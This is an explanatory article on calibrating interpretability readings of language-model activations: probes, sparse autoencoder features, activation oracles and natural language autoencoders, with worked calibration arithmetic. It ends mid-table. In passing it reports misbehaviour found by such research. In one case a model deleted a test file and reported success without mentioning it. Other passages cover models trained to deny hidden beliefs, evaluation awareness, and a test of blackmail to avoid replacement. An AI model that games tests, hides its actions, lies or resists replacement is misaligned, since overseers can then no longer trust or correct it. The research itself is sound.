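# Confidence and calibration of probe scores, sparse feature activations and free-text decoder answers

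## Three ways to read a model's activations, and what calibration means

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. This vector, called an activation, can contain information that never appears in the output, such as a guess at the user's first language or a plan for how a line of verse will end. People can't interpret the raw numbers directly, so researchers have built tools that turn an activation into a score for one property, the strengths of some named features, or a description in ordinary sentences. Each of these outputs is called a reading, and the model it describes is the target model.

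Developers already rely on these readings. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used feature strengths alongside written descriptions to examine episodes in which the model had overstepped its instructions. But a wrong reading looks just like a right one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) explain in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* that an auditor flags a model or releases it by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, and that the threshold is in the wrong place if the score does not match how often the readings are right.

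### One activation, read four times

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the line break that follows. Without intervention, the model ends the second line with "rabbit". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose this activation is h = (2, −1, 0.5), with three numbers instead of thousands. These numbers and the weights below are made up.

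A **linear probe** is a small classifier for a single property. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the property is "this text is verse", with w = (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) and b = −0.8. Then w·h = 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.5, the total is 1.7, and σ(1.7) is about 0.85. The weights are learned from labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to catch falsehoods, leaves the language model frozen and picks the w and b that minimise the average of the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) over its transcripts, where s is the total before σ is applied and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A total of 1.7 gives a loss of 0.17 if the label is +1 and 1.87 if it is −1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

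This loss is the reason for treating the probe's score as a probability. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the average of p over the training examples equals the share of positive labels among them. A probe trained on half verse and half prose will therefore average 0.5 on its training set, however rare verse is in the text it is later used on. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, some direction will often split the training set perfectly, and then the loss keeps falling as w grows and every p moves towards 0 or 1. A penalty on the size of w prevents this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tries four penalty strengths across a thousandfold range and chooses one by cross-validation, which is ordinary practice, but it means that how extreme the scores look depends partly on the penalty strength. Some probes don't produce a probability.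 The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as w and compares w·h with a cut-off.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts with nearly the same arithmetic. Each of its features has a weight vector and a constant, and the feature activation is

f = ReLU(w·h + b), where ReLU(s) is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise

With w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −0.9, one feature comes out at 1.6 on the line break. Another, with w = (−1, 1, 0.5) and b = −0.2, has a total of −2.95 and so an activation of 0. What differs from the probe is the training. No labels enter. The network has to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature,

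h ≈ b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

while keeping most of the f's at zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, in sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million features, of which training aims to keep between 10 and 150 active at a time. Names come last. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the procedure, a person or a model looks at the inputs where a direction is most active and notes what they share. The 1.6 above becomes "rabbits, 1.6" only at that point.

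The scale of a feature value such as 1.6 depends on how the SAE learned to be sparse. Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, were trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature activations, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that this shrinks the active ones. Suppose the model's activation contains an amount a of a unit-length direction, and a single feature represents it with value f. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1.6 and λ = 0.4, the feature's value is 1.4, although the model's activation has not changed. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage but use other conventions. The JumpReLU units in Gemma Scope 2 leave a total unchanged above a learned threshold and set it to zero below, with a different threshold for every feature. In a Top-K SAE, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron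 Interpretation* (2026) describes, only the k largest totals are kept, so a feature can be zero because k others scored higher.

A decoder produces text. The kind called an **activation oracle** answers a question that the user puts to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The prompt to the oracle names the layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder token for each activation, then the question. Inside the oracle, after its second layer, the method adds the target's activation v to whatever vector u the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

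u′ = u + ‖u‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the oracle receives the direction of v, rescaled to the length of its own vector. Doubling the toy activation would not change the oracle's input, but it would raise the verse probe's score from 0.85 to 0.985 and the rabbit feature's activation from 1.6 to 4.1. An oracle might write "A rabbit" when asked what the next line will end on.

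Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples. About 600,000 were requests for the text just before or after the activations, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, and 64,000 were about the hidden instructions in a system prompt. This training doesn't reward expressing doubt, and they report that the oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". Each answer still has a probability. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a probability distribution over answers, given the question and the activations. The user sees only one answer from that distribution, not how widely the probability is spread across possible answers.

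A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor sees only z and has to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, using reinforcement learning for the verbalizer. They grade the result by the fraction of variance explained:

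FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that the paper's NLAs reach. The explanation for the carrot line runs to several paragraphs. It describes playful verse about an animal and gives "rabbit" as the likely rhyme, which fits what the model then does. It also mentions a header, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the prompt. The FVE can't show which of these claims is right, because it measures reconstruction averaged over many activations. Even the error on a single activation measures only how well the explanation works as a whole.

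(Anthropic's own vocabulary has shifted here. The Mythos Preview card says that the company used to call its verbalizer an "activation oracle" and renamed it to mark the difference from the supervised training of Karvonen and colleagues.)

| Reading | Output at the line break | What training fitted it to |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for "this is verse" | 0.85 | Labels: verse or prose |
| SAE feature named "rabbits" | 1.6 | Rebuilding the activation from few features |
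| Activation oracle, asked how the next line ends | "A rabbit." | Known answers to questions about activations |
| NLA | Paragraphs on comic animal verse, with "rabbit" as the likely rhyme | Rebuilding the activation from the text |

The probe's number was fitted to labels, so we can ask whether it is accurate as a probability. The feature's number was fitted to reconstruct activations, so it can't be interpreted that way until someone measures how often the named concept is present when the feature's value is 1.6. The two kinds of text come with no number, yet they make by far the most detailed claims. An episode in the Mythos Preview card shows this trade-off. The model deleted a test file during a coding task and did not mention it when reporting success. A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active at the deletion. The verbalizer's text was more specific, describing a worry about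 being penalised by the task's grader. Neither reading came with a probability that it was correct. Anthropic was inclined to believe the text because it recurred over many tokens. They found no feature for the worry, but suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

### Calibration and separation

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a reading. Confidences are calibrated if, for every c, a share c of the readings given confidence c are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. For a probe, it is more natural to define calibration by how often the property is present than by how often the reading is right. *TCE* (2023) defines it this way, requiring the property to be present in a share q of the cases that score q. For a single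 property, it is easy to convert between the two definitions, since a probe score of 0.05 amounts to the reading "absent" with confidence 0.95.

Calibration is a property of groups of readings. It doesn't measure separation, which is how well the confidence ranks right readings above wrong ones. Researchers use a few standard measures for calibration and separation.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N readings into bins by confidence, usually five or ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of readings that are right, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of readings n:

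ECE = Σ (n/N) · |share right − average confidence|

ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which discards the gap's sign. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a given ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

The Brier score is the average of (c − r)², where r is 1 for a right reading and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and poor calibration and poor separation both raise it.

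AUROC measures only separation. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right reading has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the numbers matters, so AUROC applies to a raw feature activation or a mass-mean projection as well as to a probability. The literature also uses the name when the comparison is between two classes instead of between right and wrong readings. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for its best probe on the smallest Gemma 3 model it tests, where each pair is a deceptive and an honest response. That figure describes how well the score ranks the two classes, not whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of deception.

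In selective prediction, the user relies on separation to keep only the most confident readings and set the rest aside. The test is how the share of correct readings among those kept rises as the user keeps fewer.

### Twenty readings worked by hand

Suppose an auditor plants a different secret in each of twenty models, has a decoder name each secret, and attaches a confidence to every answer. Ten answers are right. A confidence of 0.1 can be reasonable here, because the best guess among hundreds of possible words may still be probably wrong. Each row of the table is one confidence bin of width 0.2.

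| Confidence | Readings | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap | Gap × n/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.500 | | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. Most of it is overconfidence, with only the 0.3 row erring the other way.

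The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. A pair earns one point if the right answer scores higher and half a point if the two tie. Each of the five right answers at 0.9 scores above nine wrong answers and ties with one, for 9.5 points, or 47.5 in all. The two at 0.7 score above seven and tie with two, for 8 points each, or 16 in all. The two at 0.5 get 6 points each, or 12 in all, and the one at 0.3 gets 4. The total is 79.5 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.795.

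We can use the same rows to measure accuracy under selective prediction. If the auditor keeps only the six most confident answers, 83% are correct. This falls to 70% for the top ten and 50% for all twenty.

If we replace every confidence with 0.5, the overall share of right answers, all twenty answers fall into one bin. The average confidence then equals the share right, so the ECE is exactly 0. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and keeping the most confident answers means picking at random. This useless method has a better ECE than the one in the table. Pavlovic gives the same warning with a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7 in a set where seven out of ten are cats.

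Calibration can also get worse while the ranking stays the same. If we change the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, their order is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.795. But the average confidence rises to 0.957 while only 50% of the answers are right, and the ECE rises to 0.457. Someone who acts on every answer scored above 0.9 would act on all ten wrong ones.

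Both failures raise the Brier score, which is 0.186 for the table and 0.25 for the constant 0.5. When all readings in a bin share one confidence, as they do here, the score splits exactly into three parts. The table's score is 0.25 for the difficulty of the task, minus 0.075 for the separation that the confidence achieves, plus 0.011 for its miscalibration. The total is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether a poor score comes from weak separation or from miscalibration.

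Twenty readings are too few to judge calibration. In the table, the six answers at confidence 0.9 cannot be exactly 90% right, and the closest possible result is five out of six. Across all the rows, the smallest ECE these counts allow is 0.05, so more than half of the 0.08 is due to rounding. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic gets an ECE of 0.104 for nine image classifications with five bins. With ten bins, the same nine give 0.18, or 0.24 if the one prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the higher of its two neighbouring bins. An ECE from a small sample is therefore of little use if the binning isn't reported.

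Torrielli and colleagues avoid the small-sample problem by using 6,000 answers for each method and oracle. The oracle's task is to name a secret word planted in the target model by fine-tuning. When asked to state its confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle built on Google's Gemma-2-9B behaved almost exactly like the constant method, writing "100" almost every time. It was right on 21.7% of the answers, so its ECE was 0.783 (1 minus 0.217) and its AUROC was 0.500. Writing "22" every time would have brought the ECE to about zero without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones, so they report both measures throughout.

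ECE and AUROC can also rank methods differently. On the same oracle, Torrielli and colleagues first used the probability of the word the oracle generated as the confidence, and got an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.666. Scoring each of the twenty possible words and taking the best gave a worse ECE, 0.090, but a much better AUROC, 0.922. Part of the practical difference is accuracy, since the second method was right 59% of the time and the first 22%. With 22% right overall, even a perfect ranking could not make the more confident half of the first method's answers more than about 43% right. In the second method's more confident half, at least 90% were right. An auditor looking for an unknown objective will seldom have a list of candidates to score or labelled cases to calibrate on. For that situation, Torrielli and colleagues prioritize a good ordering over a calibrated probability, because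 the auditor will start with the most confident answers and check them by hand.

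## What a reading can be checked against

To compute an ECE or an AUROC, someone must first mark each reading right or wrong. This is easy for a probe that detects verse, because a person can look at the text. It is hard for the things auditors mostly want to know about, such as a hidden goal or an unstated suspicion, because the text doesn't show them.

### Three kinds of truth

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input text, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends. The NLA's explanation of the carrot line makes claims of all three kinds. The invented header is a claim about the text. The explanation also implies that the activation at the line break carries the word "rabbit", and that the model will end the rhyme on this word. These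 are separate claims because a model could carry a word without using it. We can look up the answer only for the claim about the header.

In Denamganaï's definition, an activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced that activation. Suppose two prompts differ only in the user's name, James or John, and the model produces the same activation at the final token of both. The activation then doesn't settle the name. A decoder that answers "James" is guessing, but a grader with the James transcript will mark it right and will mark down a decoder that leaves the name out. Grading against the text therefore measures how much of the text a decoder recovers, whether by reading the activation or by guessing. Denamganaï compares true and false accounts using only claims that the transcript settles, so the comparison doesn't test claims about intentions.

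Researchers can test the other two kinds of claim indirectly by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the carrot explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the explanation picked up something the model uses. It is weaker evidence of a plan because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the edit might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. The test also doesn't show whether each individual reading is right or wrong, which calibration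 requires.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also decide in advance what the model will know. Karvonen and colleagues test oracles on 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about one word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. Torrielli and colleagues use this game for their confidence measurements. They send a copy one of 100 context prompts, such as "Hint me", and record its activations at the last ten tokens. They then ask the oracle one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" With 20 words, 100 prompts and 3 questions, this gives 6,000 samples. Grading is mechanical. An answer is correct if the first of the 20 words to appear in it is the copy's secret word, and wrong if a different one comes first or none appears.

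The design also prevents an oracle from finding the right answer by rebuilding the prompt, which its training in predicting nearby text could let it do on many tasks. Neither the prompt nor the model's reply contains the secret, and the fine-tuning conversations contain only hints, so an answer based on rebuilt text would be wrong. Some of the wrong answers, such as "password", are words copied from the prompt. An oracle guessing without the activations would get the same input for all 20 models, so any fixed answer would be right for at most one of them, or 5% of the time. The four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the oracle and the method.

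But the 6,000 samples are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 300 samples for a word come from the same fine-tuned model and some words are much easier to read than others. When the oracle for Qwen3-8B answers twenty times and its most common answer is scored, it is right 83% of the time for "moon", 12% for "rock" and 40% overall. The standard error of the overall accuracy would be about 0.6 percentage points if the samples were independent, but treating each of the 20 words as one unit gives about 4.6 points. Torrielli and colleagues allow for this by repeating their comparisons on random resamples of whole words.

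The label also reflects what a model learned, which may differ from what a particular activation holds. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the layers and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. Either the word is not yet present at the halfway point or the oracle can't read it there, and both cases are scored as the same error. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with models fine-tuned on invented biographies. Given only a person's name, the oracles for open-weight models recovered a favourite food or sport about 14% of the time. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these facts, but did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes or no. The activations may hold the facts only weakly, so we don't know what a perfect reader would score.

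It is even more doubtful that a planted fact amounts to a belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys seven families of models with planted secrets or behaviours and finds limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. It argues that it is hard to rule out that a secret-word model has only learned which hints to give, without representing the word internally. An oracle might then answer "moon" by inferring it from activations that represent night and tides.

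To get firmer labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them believes that the user is a woman. Asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender, but when it translates a first-person sentence into French, it uses the feminine "allée" and "contente". This is better evidence, but the method is circular because the researchers must already be able to detect a lie to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Their labelled cases therefore over-represent beliefs that are already detectable. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, while the three detectors that didn't read it scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's lead to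 having used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method used to plant a behaviour strongly affects how interpretable that behaviour is. Confidence calibrated on secrets planted with one method may therefore be miscalibrated on secrets planted with another, and there is even less reason to trust it on a goal that nobody planted.

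### Verdicts from an AI judge

Exact matching works for single-word answers. Researchers usually have another language model grade longer answers, and the grade depends on the prompt. *The Model Organism Lottery* uses two judge prompts, one that accepts an identification if the topic is right and one that checks specific details of the planted behaviour. The same answer can pass one and fail the other, so we can't interpret a confidence of 70% without knowing which prompt the judge was given.

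Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose a share q of readings is right, and the judge passes a share s of the right ones and a share e of the wrong ones. The overall share that passes is

m = s·q + e·(1 − q)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right readings (s = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (e = 0.10). If 80% of readings are right, the judge passes 78%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2% are right, it passes 11.7%, so a confidence calibrated on its verdicts would be about 12% when it should be 2%.

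An auditor can estimate s and e from a hand-graded sample and correct the distortion with q = (m − e) / (s − e). This assumes the error rates are the same for all readings. If the judge is more lenient towards detailed, fluent answers, and the decoder's confidence is also higher on them, calibration will partly fit the confidence to the judge's leniency.

Researchers' checks on their judges vary in how informative they are. Denamganaï used a judge to decide whether an edited explanation still meant the same thing. The judge called identical pairs "same" 97.5% of the time and heavily corrupted pairs "different" every time. But it also had to assess edits meant to alter a single claim, and it found that 48% of these changed the meaning. Good results at the two extremes don't establish its accuracy on these subtler edits. For a separate grader that scores audit reports, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues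 marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their marks, so its agreement on those 22 is not an estimate of its accuracy on new reports.

### Evaluation awareness: a case with no answer key

Models can often recognise a safety test, and may behave better because of it, so an auditor would like to know whether the model thought each transcript was a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious ways to label transcripts fail. The source of a transcript doesn't show whether the model thought it was being tested, since ordinary users also try jailbreaks and a model may treat a benchmark question as routine. Asking the model afterwards changes its input. Searching its reasoning for remarks about tests gives only a lower bound on how often it thinks it is being tested. The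 paper cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The share of evaluations the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two versions, while spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues built a substitute label by training a model to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign responds to the idea of evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers, but in 94% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. It is only a partial label, though. It appeared on almost every exam question from the MMLU benchmark, and across prompts it correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions, but not with its remarks about the intent behind a request. In one set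 of agentic scenarios, it appeared less than 1% of the time even when the prompt announced a test. None of the detectors they tried, including probes and activation oracles, predicted the sign reliably, and part of the reason may be that the sign tracks exam format more than suspicion of being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure test awareness without labels for individual transcripts. They take 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, generate an NLA explanation for each token, and have a grader model decide whether the explanation refers to a test. They flag a transcript if at least one explanation does. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This validates the grader's reading of the explanations, but doesn't show whether the explanations are right about the model. The grading also depends on a fine distinction.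 "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as awareness because it names a benchmark, while "Indian chemistry exam format" does not.

They then changed conditions that ought to affect the model's belief and looked at whether the measure followed.

- **Tests against ordinary use.** The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have picked up the topic. The authors treat this rate as an approximate noise floor. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% doesn't stand out.
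- **Steering.** The authors added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at a tenth of a typical activation's length. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This shows that the NLA responds to that direction. It is weaker evidence about naturally arising beliefs, because the added vector is part of the activation that the NLA reads.
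- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. The rewriting also removes the exam format, so some of the fall could come from the NLA no longer having a format to describe.

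Each result has another possible explanation, but no single alternative explains all three. Together, the results make it likely that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief, but they don't show how strong a belief a given value corresponds to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and they call the rule of flagging on any of 50 tokens arbitrary.

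Under that rule, the result depends heavily on how many tokens are sampled. If 1% of a response's tokens have explanations that mention a test, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% of the time. A sample of 200 would do so 87% of the time, with no change in the model. The rule can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. The remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations for the tokens next to it didn't mention a test.

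Directional evidence like this can support comparisons, which is the paper's recommended use of the measure. A developer with two versions of a safety test could run both on the same model and prefer the one with the lower rate, if the responses are similar in length and the grader makes similar errors on both.

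## Turning a probe score into a probability

A probe is easier to check than a decoder's account of test awareness, because training the probe already required cases with known answers. A developer can hold some of those cases back and measure how often the property is present when the score is 0.9. The rate is often far from 90%, but much of the error follows a regular pattern that a formula with one or two fitted numbers can remove.

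### When the score is not a probability

The logistic formula gives true probabilities if the log-odds of the property, log(p / (1 − p)), are a linear function of the activation and training has found that function. For this reason, *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes logistic regression as more likely than other classifiers to be calibrated without further work. Some probes on language models are also calibrated without further work. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.010 or less for two probes on four kinds of text. These low ECEs may reflect an easy task, since scores near 0 or 1 are well calibrated when they are almost never wrong.

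Finding the right function takes more examples than one might expect. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 dimensions and drew the labels from a logistic model. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average and also had random error. From their figures, we can calculate that the fitted total for a new case is 1.5 times the true total plus noise with a variance of about 4.5, while the true totals have a variance of 5. Cases with a fitted total of 2.2 get a score of 0.90, but their true total averages about 1.05, and only about 70% of them have the property.

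*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident at every score, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but experiments on real data showed the same tendency. Probes usually have far fewer examples than the paper's simulations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes on 800 examples to recognise correct medical answers, using activations with 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions. When a probe has fewer examples than dimensions, as these did, only the penalty keeps its scores away from 0 and 1.

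The penalty strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, varied the penalty on an image classifier and found that calibration kept improving as the penalty rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Too strong a penalty makes the probe underconfident, because it shrinks w until every total is close to the constant b.

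A probe produces one total per token, and the developer must combine these into one score for the whole text, which introduces a further distortion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for combining them. Suppose a text has four tokens with totals of −2, −1, 0 and 5.

| Rule | Combined total | Score |
|---|---|---|
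| Average the totals | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Average them with weights proportional to e^(total/5) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Take the largest | 5 | 0.99 |

Averaging the four probabilities instead of the totals gives 0.47. McKenzie and colleagues train the weights with the rule already in place, which fits the scale to the rule, but only for texts like those in their training set, which had roughly 20 to 200 words. Under the third rule, a conversation of several thousand tokens will tend to score higher just because it has more chances to produce a large total.

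### Fitting a correction

Correcting a probe's scores requires three separate sets of labelled cases. The developer fits the probe on the first, fits a rescaling of its scores on the second (the calibration set), and measures calibration on the third. If the developer reuses the training cases for the rescaling, the resulting probabilities end up too close to 0 and 1, according to scikit-learn's documentation, because the probe separates those cases better than it will separate new ones. Estimating performance without a separate test set is also risky here. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) shows that Harrell's bootstrap, a standard method for doing so, can overstate a model's ranking ability and understate its Brier score when there are many dimensions and the signal is weak.

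The three sets should also come from different sources. If two versions of a question are in different sets, the test partly measures memory of that question. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, a study of outdated answers such as the name of a company's former chief executive, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided this by assigning each company, country or team to a single set. They used 60% of them to fit the probe, 15% for the final test, and the remaining quarter for rescaling and choosing an alarm threshold. When Torrielli and colleagues rescaled decoder confidences, almost every method's ECE fell close to zero if samples were divided at random, but the results were worse when the test used secret words absent from the calibration set.

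Three rescalings are in common use. Write s for the probe's total, w·h + b, and q for the corrected probability. Temperature scaling divides the total by a positive number T:

q = σ(s / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. In the simulated example above, T = 2.6 turns the score of 0.90 into the correct 0.70. But a total of 0 gives 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't repair a probe whose scores are all too high or all too low. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant:

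q = σ(a·s + c)

Its two numbers, a and c, again minimise the log loss. This formula is exactly right if the totals of positive cases and of negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Let m₁ and m₀ be the means of the two curves, v their shared variance, and π the share of positive cases. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds = s·(m₁ − m₀)/v − (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v) + log(π / (1 − π))

which is a straight line in s. If one curve is wider than the other, the true relation bends and Platt scaling only approximates it.

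Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the curves. It looks for a function g that minimises

Σ (y − g(s))², where g never decreases as s increases

and y is 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. Suppose six calibration cases, in order of their totals, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This flexibility is useful for correcting an irregular curve, but here it has also produced certainty from two cases at each end.

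The methods differ in how much data they need. Temperature scaling estimates one number, so it can work with a small calibration set. Platt scaling estimates two, and Mishra and colleagues got a large improvement from it with about 100 cases. The scikit-learn documentation recommends isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 cases. These counts assume independent cases, so a thousand responses from ten conversations are closer to ten cases than to a thousand.

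Rescaling can work well when the calibration and test data are similar. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) tests a detector that combines activations from several layers to predict when a language model will hallucinate. A correction fitted on validation data lowered the detector's ECE on separate test data from 0.142 to 0.031.

### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change it. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is when a is positive. A negative a means the probe ranked the calibration cases worse than chance. This is more likely to come from a mistake or a change in the data than from a useful probe whose scores need reversing. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because it creates ties. In the six-case example, the AUROC rises from 0.89 to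 0.94, but only because the method decided which cases to pool using the same labels that the AUROC is computed from.

One of Mishra and colleagues' medical probes scored a wrong answer to a question about p-values at 1.000 and the correct answer at 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249. The new scores are less misleading because they no longer imply near-certainty, but the wrong answer still ranks first.

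When a probe ranks cases little better than chance, a good rescaling moves every score towards the base rate. Hossain and colleagues' detector had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.66, so even perfectly calibrated scores would rarely distinguish one case from another. Improving the ranking requires a different direction w, which means more training. McKenzie and colleagues found that further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved their probes' AUROC.

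### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train and calibrate probes on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, while the property they are looking for is rare in deployment. A probability calibrated on balanced data is then much too high. Write π₀ for the share of positive cases in the calibration set and π for the share in deployment. The correction is

odds in deployment = calibrated odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

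The divisor is 1 for a balanced calibration set, which has equal numbers of positives and negatives. A calibrated score of 0.90 has odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9. At a base rate of 1%, the odds become 9 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.091, which is a probability of about 8%.

If a probe is calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.90 is nine times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. Suppose 9 in every 1,000 positive cases and 1 in every 1,000 negative cases receive that score. With a base rate of 1%, 100,000 cases would include 9 positives and 99 negatives with that score, so the probability that such a case is positive is 9/108, or 8.3%.

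| Calibrated on balanced data | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
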